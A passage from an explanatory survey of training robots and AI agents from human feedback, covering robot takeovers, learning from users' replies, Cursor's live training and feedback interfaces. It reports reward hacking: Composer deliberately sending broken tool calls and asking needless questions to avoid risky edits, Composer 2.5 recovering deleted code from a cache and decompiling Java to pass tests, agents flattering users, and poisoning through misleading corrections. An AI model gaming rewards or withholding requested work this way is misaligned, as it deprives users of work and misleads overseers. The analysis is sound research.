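PACT tries to find the mistake that led to a takeover and lower its value. A small network first learns from the demonstrations to estimate progress, on the assumption that step 30 of a 100-step demonstration is 30% of the way. If estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, the program marks the start of a mistake there. It then compares the critic's scores for the robot's intended action and the trainer's action at the moment of the takeover. If the scores are 0.60 and 0.50, the critic has wrongly rated the robot's action higher by 0.10. The program subtracts up to this amount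 from the values that the critic learns for the marked steps. The last step loses the full 0.10 and the first about 0.005, since an early step is less clearly to blame. If the critic already scores the trainer's action higher, the program leaves the values unchanged.

On the marked steps, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the discounted reward that followed by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the task, while PACT's critic underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's error was larger on four of the five tasks. However, the reward that followed includes what the trainer's rescue earned, so a lower estimate may be closer to what the robot could achieve alone. In a test on one task, removing PACT's correction to the critic's estimates lowered success after 30 minutes from 90% to 60%. PACT also pushes the policy towards the trainer's actions, much as OHP-RL does, and removing that part lowered success to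 80%.

### RECAP: corrections and practice together

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. RECAP, the method behind π∗0.6, applies a related idea to a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Physical Intelligence released it in November 2025, and Amin and colleagues presented it at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

The model and its value function first train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks. The model then trains on demonstrations of the task at hand. RECAP then proceeds in rounds of four steps each.

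The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes.

**Training the value function.** The agent loses 1 point at every step, plus a large penalty if the run fails. The value of a situation in a successful run is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function learns from all the runs so far to predict this value.

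**Labelling actions.** To estimate an action's advantage, the program looks 50 steps ahead. Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 400 more steps to finish the task, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectations. If the robot instead drops the coffee filter and the prediction rises to 420, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70. The program labels roughly the best 40% of the robot's actions "positive" and the rest "negative". It labels all of the expert's corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts.

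The policy learns to imitate everything in the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. While the robot is running, the program always sets the label to positive.

The final step improves the policy because the model learns which actions go with which label. Suppose half the recorded grasps are by a cup's handle and half by its rim, and that 80% of the handle grasps are positive but only 20% of the rim grasps. Among the positive examples, handle grasps make up

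(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%,

so a model that imitates positive examples grasps the handle 80% of the time instead of 50%. The bad examples still help, since they show the model what to keep separate. Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same data with two standard alternatives, AWR and PPO, and both completed far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour.

The table compares the final robots with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it rises with both speed and reliability.

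| Task | Runs without corrections | Runs with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, after a drop in the first round |

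Final success rates were above 90% for every task except the varied laundry, for which the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. One robot made espresso for 13 hours.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the corrections, because Amin and colleagues didn't run any task both with and without them. The T-shirt result shows that practice and success labels can be enough on a task the robot already does fairly well. The three harder tasks combined practice with corrections. In a further test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position that often led it to fold the collar under. After training, it succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers attribute this entirely to practice, without any corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction runs for the same test, so it doesn't settle the question.

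They think corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find by itself, while practice improves speed and fine detail. They left corrections out of the T-shirt task because the robot had become almost as fast as the expert, which made it hard to correct. Their view fits HIL-SERL's tests without takeovers, where robots failed completely on the hardest task.

### When people step in, and how well they steer

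RECAP labels every correction positive, which assumes that experts correct well. Other work uses simulated trainers that step in whenever the robot's latest action is poor, which assumes that people do the same. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions on real people. Eight participants, all familiar with steering robots, each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs. To judge each action, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task, with a value function that estimated how far the arm was from success.

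People tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress, when the estimated value had stopped rising or had begun to fall over the preceding steps. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. For example, a trainer may watch the gripper hover beside a cup for a while before reaching for the controls, although no single movement was clearly wrong.

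The researchers turned this into a simple rule that predicts a takeover when recent progress falls below a threshold. On unseen data, the rule predicted 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on the latest action. Only 17.5% of its predictions were correct, though, compared with 11% for the other rule and 8% for guessing. Stalled progress is therefore a better cue than a single bad action, but it leaves most of the timing of takeovers unexplained. The instructions may also have influenced the result. The researchers report that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress, which may have been what they were told to do.

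The corrections were often poor. After an average human correction, the arm needed 3.16 times as many steps to reach its goal as after the best action. In ordinary demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. About 30% of takeovers left the arm further from success than when they began. The trainer's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. This may be partly because takeovers start in awkward positions that the trainer did not choose. The participants also had only two camera views and a 3D mouse, so people with better controls might do better.

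Takeovers are harder still with humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, an operator wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment had to match their own posture to the robot's before taking over. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hands back at first. Robots trained with HG-DAgger copied this hesitation and did worse than robots trained only on demonstrations at both tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. The researchers therefore gave this settling-in period a failure penalty, so that the robot would learn mainly from the recovery that followed. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. When steering is this difficult, telling the robot what to change may be easier, and the next section covers learning from such remarks.

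### Two critics, so that rescues don't reward mistakes

If corrections are useful but often clumsy, a robot should try them without having to copy them. Q-OIL does this by adding a small bonus to the reward for every step in which the trainer is in control. The bonus encourages the policy to act as the trainer did, but the policy still learns from the ordinary task reward whether that was worthwhile. As takeovers become rarer, steps with the bonus make up a smaller share of the training data.

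With a single critic, the bonus has a bad side effect. In the earlier example, a clean grasp was worth 0.81, and a clumsy one followed by a three-step rescue was worth 0.73. Suppose each step of the rescue now earns a bonus of 0.1, and the robot has learned to repeat the rescue by itself. The value of the clumsy grasp becomes

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ × 1.1 = 0.97,

which is more than the clean grasp. The robot would learn to tip the cup over in order to pick it up again.

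Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. The task critic ignores the bonuses. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step, but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + 0.9 × (task critic's value of the next situation).

The clumsy grasp was the robot's own action, so it gets no bonus. The task critic values the situation after the grasp at 0.81, so the grasp gets 0 + 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, as before. The first step of the rescue gets 0 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, instead of the 0.81 it would get without a bonus. The policy learns from the optimistic critic, so it favours the trainer's rescue once the cup has fallen, but the bonus doesn't reward knocking the cup over.

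The researchers saw the side effect in a simulation on a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. On simulated robot tasks, the version with one critic did worse as the bonus grew, while the version with two was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also trained two-armed robots to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack and to pour coffee beans from a test tube. Q-OIL completed the backpack task in 50% of tests and the pouring task in 70%, compared with 0% and 30% for the same method without the bonus. Trainers also spent a larger share of the time steering when there was no bonus. Each pouring result comes from ten tests. The two critics solve only part of the credit problem, because they keep credit for the bonus from reaching the mistake but not credit for the final success. PACT addresses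 this remaining problem.

### Automating the person who intervenes

All of these methods require somebody to watch the robot throughout training. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to replace that person with fixed rules based on one recorded demonstration. They first listed the situations in which HIL-SERL needs a takeover: the arm oscillates on the spot, moves steadily away from its target, runs into an obstacle, or jams against the object it is working on. Most of these are failures to make progress, which matches what participants in the Q-OIL study responded to.

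Their system, AutoSERL, has three rules:

- A window slides along the demonstrated path as time passes. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the path inside the window, the program moves it back to the nearest point, unless that would mean going backwards.
- If the arm makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten interventions in a run, the program stops intervening altogether, so that the robot can improve on the demonstration.

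AutoSERL reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a human trainer, on five of six tasks, such as inserting a plug and opening a drawer. Every run here started from the same position, which suits AutoSERL because it follows a recorded path. In Lin and colleagues' tests on five other tasks, AutoSERL averaged 74% success, ten points below HIL-SERL, and people still had to steer 14% of the time.

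Lin and colleagues' own system, UniIntervene++, learns when to help. At each decision point, it chooses between leaving the robot's policy in control, steering the arm towards a successful demonstration, and running a programmed sequence of movements for the task. It learns the value of each choice from the rewards that follow, minus a penalty for helping. But if help is reliable, the system might keep choosing it and never test whether the robot has improved. It therefore sets aside periods in which the robot must act alone, and lengthens them when the robot keeps up with the progress shown in the demonstrations. The robots succeeded in 90% of tests on average, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL, while human steering fell from 54% of the time to 0.8%.

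That last figure counts only the time at the controls, and a person still has to be ready to take over for safety. People also provide the demonstrations that both systems follow. For AutoSERL, they choose the two recovery points and label each run as a success or failure. UniIntervene++ needs a workable plan for the task and estimates of where the objects are. Both systems intervene based on measured progress, recorded paths and the task reward. If the table-clearing robot took away a guest's unfinished dinner along the demonstrated path, these signals would not trigger either system to intervene, but a person in the room would stop the robot.

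## Learning from what users of AI agents say and do next

People who use an AI agent for work usually respond to it by sending another message, running the code it wrote, or deleting that code. They rarely rate the agent or take over its controls. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to raise a time limit in a program's settings. The agent overwrites the settings file without opening it, which erases all the other settings. The user replies, "You should have checked the file first." The user mainly wants the file repaired, but the reply also contains a lesson for the next task.

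### From one reply to a training update

Wang and colleagues use this reply as an example in describing OpenClaw-RL, a system released in March 2026 that trains the model behind a personal assistant while people are using it. The system handles the reply in four steps:

1. A second language model, the judge, reads the agent's response and the user's reply. It votes +1 if the response did what the user wanted, −1 if it didn't, and 0 if the reply leaves this unclear. If the judge votes several times, the majority counts. Here the vote is −1.
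2. The judge decides whether the reply contains information that would have improved the response. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Read the existing settings file before changing it."
3. The program adds the hint to the user's original request and computes how likely the same model would then have been to write each part of its response.
4. Training makes the parts that fit the hint more likely and the parts that conflict with it less likely, even when no hint is in view.

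Error messages and test results go through the same steps.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word, and its policy gives a probability for each possible next token. Suppose that when the agent chose its first command, the model gave "write" a probability of 0.6 and "read" 0.3. With the hint in view, it gives "write" 0.1 and "read" 0.85. The advantage of a token v is

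A(v) = w(v) × [log P(v, with hint) − log P(v, without hint)],

where w(v) is the token's original probability, rescaled so that the four likeliest tokens add up to 1. The program also limits the difference in brackets to between −1 and 1, so that no single hint can change the model too much. For "write", the difference is log(0.1 ÷ 0.6) = −1.79, which becomes −1. For "read", it is log(0.85 ÷ 0.3) = 1.04, which becomes 1. If the four likeliest tokens have nearly all the probability, the advantages are about −0.6 and 0.3. The model with the hint acts as a teacher for the model without it, a technique called *self-distillation*.

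The judge's vote is much cruder. A vote of −1 counts equally against every token in the response, including the new time limit, which was correct. But only some replies contain a usable hint, so Wang and colleagues combine the two signals in one loss:

L = w_RL × L_GRPO + w_OPD × L_OPD.

The first term is a standard reinforcement learning loss that uses the vote as the advantage, and the second uses the advantages from the hint. Both terms have a weight of 1. When a reply contains no hint, the second term is 0.

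A vague or mistaken hint can make training unstable, so the judge writes three candidates and the program picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. This keeps updates moderate but doesn't check whether the hint is right. With a larger model, agents needed about 12.5 sessions to learn their users' preferences when the program chose hints this way, compared with 16.1 when it chose at random.

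The vote can also be wrong about what the user meant, because the judge's instructions count any request for a change as negative feedback. If a user gets a correct two-page report and then asks for a one-page version, training makes the original report less likely, even though the user may not have thought of a shorter version until they read the original.

### How quickly the agents adapted

Wang and colleagues tested the system by having another language model play a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who gave the agent tasks based on school mathematics problems. The student disliked answers that looked AI-written, with bold text and numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's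 first response to suit the user three times in a row.

| Training signal | Sessions, one model for all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Vote and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Vote only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| None; a program called Mem0 stores notes instead | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Training on both signals worked better than training on either alone. When each user had a separate model, though, training on both was no faster than storing notes about the user and showing them to the agent. The advantage of training is that the agent doesn't need to reread the notes each time.

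The preferences were also easy to satisfy superficially. A response passed the teaching assistant's test if it was at least 100 tokens long, and the teacher's if it used warm phrases such as "well done!" In one published example, the untrained agent gave only the correct answer, 189 hours. The trained agent wrote several sentences of praise with emojis and congratulated the student on leaving out a division that the problem didn't require. That response passed the friendliness test, but a real teacher might have asked for a rewrite.

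There is better evidence that explanations are worth learning from. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an expert model review other agents' mistakes in customer service and online shopping, correcting each action and explaining in writing what had gone wrong. Agents trained on both the corrections and the explanations succeeded 8.4 percentage points more often, on average, than agents trained only on the corrections. The expert could see information such as the reference solution. When it couldn't, the success rate of three smaller agents on the customer service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points. A user's explanation may be similarly valuable when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as which settings the program needs.

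### Using the reply without a judge

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave out the judge and the hint. They show the model the user's next message itself, with an instruction to use it as a guide for answering the earlier request. The advantage of the i-th token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) ÷ π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)],

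where x is the conversation so far and o is the user's next message. In one of their examples, the user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes and then repeats the statement as a full sentence, and the user complains that they wanted only one word. With the complaint in view, the extra words become less likely, so training discourages them. If the user had moved on to an unrelated question, the probabilities would have changed little, and the model would have learned almost nothing.

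The researchers relate this to reward by assuming, for simplicity, that users choose their messages according to how satisfied they are and that the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The average advantage of a response is then the user's hidden reward for it minus a second term, which they describe as a normalisation, although it also depends on the response. If users reply the same way to good and bad responses, the two terms cancel and the advantage is zero, so the method can learn only from differences in how users react to different responses.

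The main test used messages from real people, unlike OpenClaw-RL's experiment. The researchers trained several models on 14,000 conversations that people had with older OpenAI models, drawn from a collection filtered for signs of feedback. The win rate of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With unfiltered conversations, the gains were about half as large, and Qwen3-8B's score on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

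Training a smaller model to copy the logged responses halved its win rate on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 18.9%. Using the follow-up messages raised it to 46.1%. The follow-up messages therefore contained useful information, even though many of the responses were poor.

In a separate test of personalisation, another language model played a user who preferred short, casual answers. After 50 replies from this user, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, which the same language model judged. When the user's preference reversed after 250 replies, the trained model soon adapted to the new preference.

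An agent that adapts this readily can also learn from a malicious user. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that trains on them directly, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation.

### Several lessons in one message

A message may contain more than one kind of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message that corrects a fact, asks for an analogy with a kitchen and requests an unrelated poem. If the model is trained on the whole message as feedback on its original answer, it may start using kitchen analogies for everybody.

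Their system splits the message into parts and checks, for each part, whether every fully acceptable answer to the original request would have satisfied it. The factual correction passes this test, so the system uses it to change the model's default behaviour. The analogy was optional, so the system uses it to train a second component that decides, based on the task and the default answer, whether to suggest a refinement. The poem is a separate request and provides no feedback on the earlier answer. In the settings example, preserving the other settings would be a general requirement, while a request for comments in French might apply only to that user's team.

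The language model being trained also separates optional preferences from requirements. If it misclassifies an optional preference as a requirement, the error directly changes its default behaviour.

### Matching a reaction to the right part of a conversation

A user may react to several things an agent does during a half-hour conversation. If training uses only the final result, a useful question, a mistake and its later repair all get equal credit when the conversation succeeds. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) divides the conversation into segments. Each segment is everything the agent does between two user messages, and the second message serves as feedback on it.

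Confirming a step or supplying information that the agent asked for counts as +1, a vague reply as 0, and challenging a proposed solution as −1. The program compares these reactions across several attempts at the same task. The advantage of a segment is

A = outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts and two succeed. The average outcome and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a success has an outcome advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 1. The second segment gets a reaction of +1 in three attempts and −1 in one. The same calculation gives reaction advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. If the segment with the −1 reaction belongs to a successful attempt, its total advantage is 1 + 0.5 × (−1.73) = 0.13. If the second segment of the other successful attempt got +1, its total is 1 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 1.29. The agent still learns mainly from success, but training reinforces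 the segment the user objected to much less.

On nine sets of customer service tasks, adding reactions raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. In single runs with the smaller model, reactions helped only when the program matched them to the correct segment. Agents scored 39.4% with correctly matched reactions, 34.7% without reactions, 33.9% with reactions matched to a segment one turn away, and 32.7% with random reactions.

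About 97% of the larger model's total gain came from two of the nine sets, both on telecom support, where the agent has to guide a customer through repairs on the customer's own phone. Success on these rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%, while the other seven sets improved by less than half a point on average. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions are especially informative in telecom support because customers can see whether an instruction worked. This doesn't fully explain the result, since the reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks. The agents may instead have learned a general skill for working with customers, which telecom support tests most.

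Applying the method to real users would raise two further problems. The experiments used simulated users, played by a program that privately labelled each of its messages as a confirmation, a challenge and so on. A deployed system would have to infer these labels from the text. Real users also can't repeat the same conversation several times so that a program can compare attempts. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, found that an agent that learns from only one evaluated attempt per task may miss better behaviour. They let the agent make more attempts and score those itself, which helps only if the benefit of exploring outweighs the harm from its scoring errors.

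### Cursor Tab: accepted and rejected suggestions

The coding tool Cursor has been trained on feedback from real users at a much larger scale. SpaceX renamed it Grok Build at the end of November 2026 but kept the software that runs its agents (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The company's posts about training use the old name.

Programmers accept suggestions from its code-suggestion model, Tab, by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple scheme: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns

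0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The best policy is therefore to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

The learning algorithm needs reactions to the current version of the model, so the company has to release each update before it can collect data for the next. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose users had accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions before. The new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept 38.4% of them, or about 30 again. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The improvement seems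 to have come mainly from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

### Composer: reactions to whole edits

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code in several places, so users can't evaluate its work with a single keypress. In their later post, Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle in which the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if they show no serious decline. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

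The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, the first two only slightly. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. If the figures are relative changes, a rate of 10 dissatisfied messages per 100 requests would have fallen to about 9.7. The first two measures also resemble the user responses that training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of improvement in anything users don't react to.

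By May 2026 Cursor was also using hints, much as OpenClaw-RL does, but constructed them itself. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. One such error among hundreds of correct tool calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and trains the model towards the choice it would have made if it had seen the reminder.

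### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Training on live use led Composer to two forms of *reward hacking*, meaning it scored well on the reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent sends to read a file or run a program. The company originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately sending broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. A genuine attempt then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call brings no penalty. Training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, which makes broken calls more likely. The company fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is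 worse than the −0.4 average for a genuine attempt.

In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the code it wrote and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The Tab model has a similar incentive to do nothing when it is unsure, but that is intentional, because the programmer can simply keep typing. A Composer user who asked for an edit gets a question instead. The company wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too often, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The company noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward to stop it. Jackson and colleagues do not describe the new formula.

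Training with simulated users can also lead agents to ask needless questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent trained on tasks where the user initially left out some information, which the agent sometimes had to ask for. Afterwards, it asked unnecessary questions in other kinds of conversation too. The developers added two automatic graders to its reward, one for unnecessary additions such as follow-up questions and one for withholding an answer, and the problem became less common. Zhao and colleagues' scheme might encourage the same habit, since an agent gets +1 when a user supplies information it asked for, whether or not it needed to ask.

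### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and interprets data. But they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object if it isn't, so their complaints alert the company to the flaw the model tried to exploit.

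This works only if users notice the failure and the company's records preserve their reaction. Neither of the two exploits shows this happening. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the company was discarding those examples. It discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, not because users' complaints lowered the reward. Still, the company found the problem in data from live use, and a simulation with unrealistically patient users might not have exposed it.

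Failures that users miss are harder to correct. Suppose a careful way of editing code fails 5% of the time, and users notice every failure. A shortcut fails 10% of the time, but users notice only a fifth of those failures. If the reward is +1 for each apparent success and −1 for each noticed failure, the careful method averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and the shortcut averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Training then favours the shortcut, even though it fails twice as often. An edit with a hidden security flaw can also stay in the code and count as a success for months. At the time of the post, Composer usually received its feedback within an hour.

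*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured what such mistakes can do to an agent. Small models worked through simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In the shopping tasks, the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right but sometimes gave up politely. One judge mistook these polite endings for success, and three of the five agents trained with it collapsed after the first night of training. A later judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five agents trained with this judge stayed close to agents trained on the true results, but they had declined by day 60 because they had too few examples to learn from.

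In the customer service tasks, the simulated customer could read the conversation but couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the company's database. The judge interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. A better judge of reactions would not have helped, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. OpenClaw-RL's judge has instructions to count thanks as a sign of success, so it could make the same mistake. Across 97 two-week runs on the shopping tasks, agents did worse the more failures their lessons included, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

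Some failures that users do notice are never recorded in a useful form. A programmer who gives up on an agent and writes the code by hand may not send a complaint. Users may also reward flattery, which a later section examines. Checking agents' work becomes harder as they do more of it at once. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as the emerging bottleneck in software development.

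Companies can look for exploits without waiting for users to object. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor removed features from existing programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding those features so that the tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. AI monitoring tools helped Cursor find these shortcuts, which the test results alone would not have shown.

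## What the interface shows and what it lets people answer

People can judge only the behaviour that an interface displays, and only with the answers it offers. Suppose the trainer of the table-clearing robot watches silent two-second clips and picks the better of each pair. The trainer can't hear the plates clattering and has no way to say that both clips are bad. However careful the trainer is, the reward model will lack this information too.

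*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) breaks feedback collection into steps. A program samples the agent's behaviour, turns it into something a person can look at, and displays it. The person then explores the display and answers. Shi argues that researchers often treat these steps as implementation details, although they affect how good the answers are and how quickly they can be collected.

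Shi gives the example of InstructGPT, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. People ranked four to nine of its replies at a time instead of comparing two. A ranking of nine replies contains 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 comparisons, which would take much longer to collect one by one. But each reply appears in eight of those comparisons, and a model trained on them as separate examples can overfit. The developers therefore processed all the comparisons for a prompt together.

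### Rating one clip or comparing two

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* classifies feedback along nine dimensions, based on a survey of 141 papers. Two of them, whether an answer is absolute or relative and how many possible answers there are, help to compare simple answer formats. Calling a clip good or bad is absolute, while choosing the better of two clips is relative. Both formats have two possible answers, so an answer provides at most one bit of information, but only the absolute format can reveal that both clips are bad.

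In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people taught a simulated robot to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 choices, and they found rating less demanding and less frustrating. However, each choice covers two clips, so they judged about 17 clips a minute when choosing and 14 when rating. On the running and swimming tasks, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on choices, or better.

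To turn ratings into rewards, White and colleagues set the reward range for each rating by how often the trainer uses it, because some trainers are more generous than others. Suppose a trainer has rated 100 clips, calling 30 bad, 50 all right and 20 good. The program ranks the clips from lowest to highest predicted reward and draws one boundary between the 30th and 31st and another between the 80th and 81st. It then adjusts the reward model so that each clip's predicted reward moves towards the range that matches its rating.

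Rating clips works if a trainer's standard stays the same. In the virtual-dog experiment, people's ratings of a step depended on how the dog had behaved before, so a clip rated "good" early in training might be rated only "all right" later. Comparisons avoid much of this problem because the trainer judges both clips at the same moment. Ratings also don't show which of two clips in the same category is better, so the researchers suggest starting with ratings and refining the result with comparisons.

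One of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running robot on scales with two to eight categories. Agents did better with three to seven categories than with two or eight. More categories would separate more clips, but the researchers suspect that people find it hard to give eight categories distinct meanings. This result comes from one rater and three runs per scale.

### Scores with earlier examples in view

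An interface can help trainers score consistently by showing them runs they have already scored. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a person gives each whole run a score from 0 to 10. Next to the new run, the interface shows four that the person has already scored, two with the closest predicted reward and two with the most similar movements. The person can revise the old scores, or skip the new run if it is too hard to score.

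The program can compare each run with every other scored run, so 300 scores yield 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs. It trusts a pair more if the scores are further apart. When two scores differ by d points, the reward model trains towards a probability of

1 − 1 ÷ (2 × (d + 2)²)

that the run with the higher score is better. A gap of one point gives 0.94, and a gap of five gives 0.99. In one of their tests, random errors in the scores did less harm with this adjustment than when the program treated every pair as certain.

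Most of the results come from a scripted teacher that converted the true reward into a score. The test with real people was very small, with either two or four users (the paper gives both numbers). They taught a simulated robot arm to press a button with about 300 scores. The researchers didn't compare the interface with a version that hid the earlier runs, so it isn't clear how much showing them helped.

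### Sliders between two options

A slider keeps the comparison but also asks how strong the preference is. In Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, the slider runs from −1, a strong preference for route B, to 1, a strong preference for route A. The researchers assume that a person without any error would set it to

(reward of A − reward of B) ÷ β,

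and would leave it at the end of the scale if the result falls outside the range. The number β is the difference in reward at which the person moves the slider all the way. If β is 5, a difference of 2 points puts the slider at 0.4. Somebody with the same opinion but a β of 10 would put it at 0.2. The program estimates β for each person, along with the reward.

If people answered precisely, a slider would be much more informative than a choice. A choice of A shows only that A has the higher reward, while a slider at 0.4 also gives the size of the difference relative to β. In a driving simulation with small random errors, the learned rewards matched the true ones better after 20 slider answers than after 20 choices that allowed ties. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, sliders scored 0.86 and choices 0.77 when the program selected the most informative questions. When it asked questions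 at random, sliders scored 0.75 and choices 0.64.

Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot learned how each person wanted a drink served, such as whether to carry it over a pan or behind it. After ten answers in each format, the robot predicted people's later slider positions significantly better when it had learned from sliders than from plain choices. This test favours the slider, because the later questions used the same format. People rated the routes learned from the two formats about equally. They also found plain choices slightly easier and sliders no more expressive.

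Human error may explain part of the difference between the simulation and the studies. The simulation used errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, but after pilot trials the researchers assumed 0.35 for people. With that much error, a person whose exact answer would be 0.4 puts the slider between 0.05 and 0.75 about two-thirds of the time. The program therefore can't treat neighbouring positions on the 21-position slider as different opinions.

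| Format | Possible answers | Effort | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad rating | 2 | 14 answers a minute in White and colleagues' study | The trainer's standard may change |
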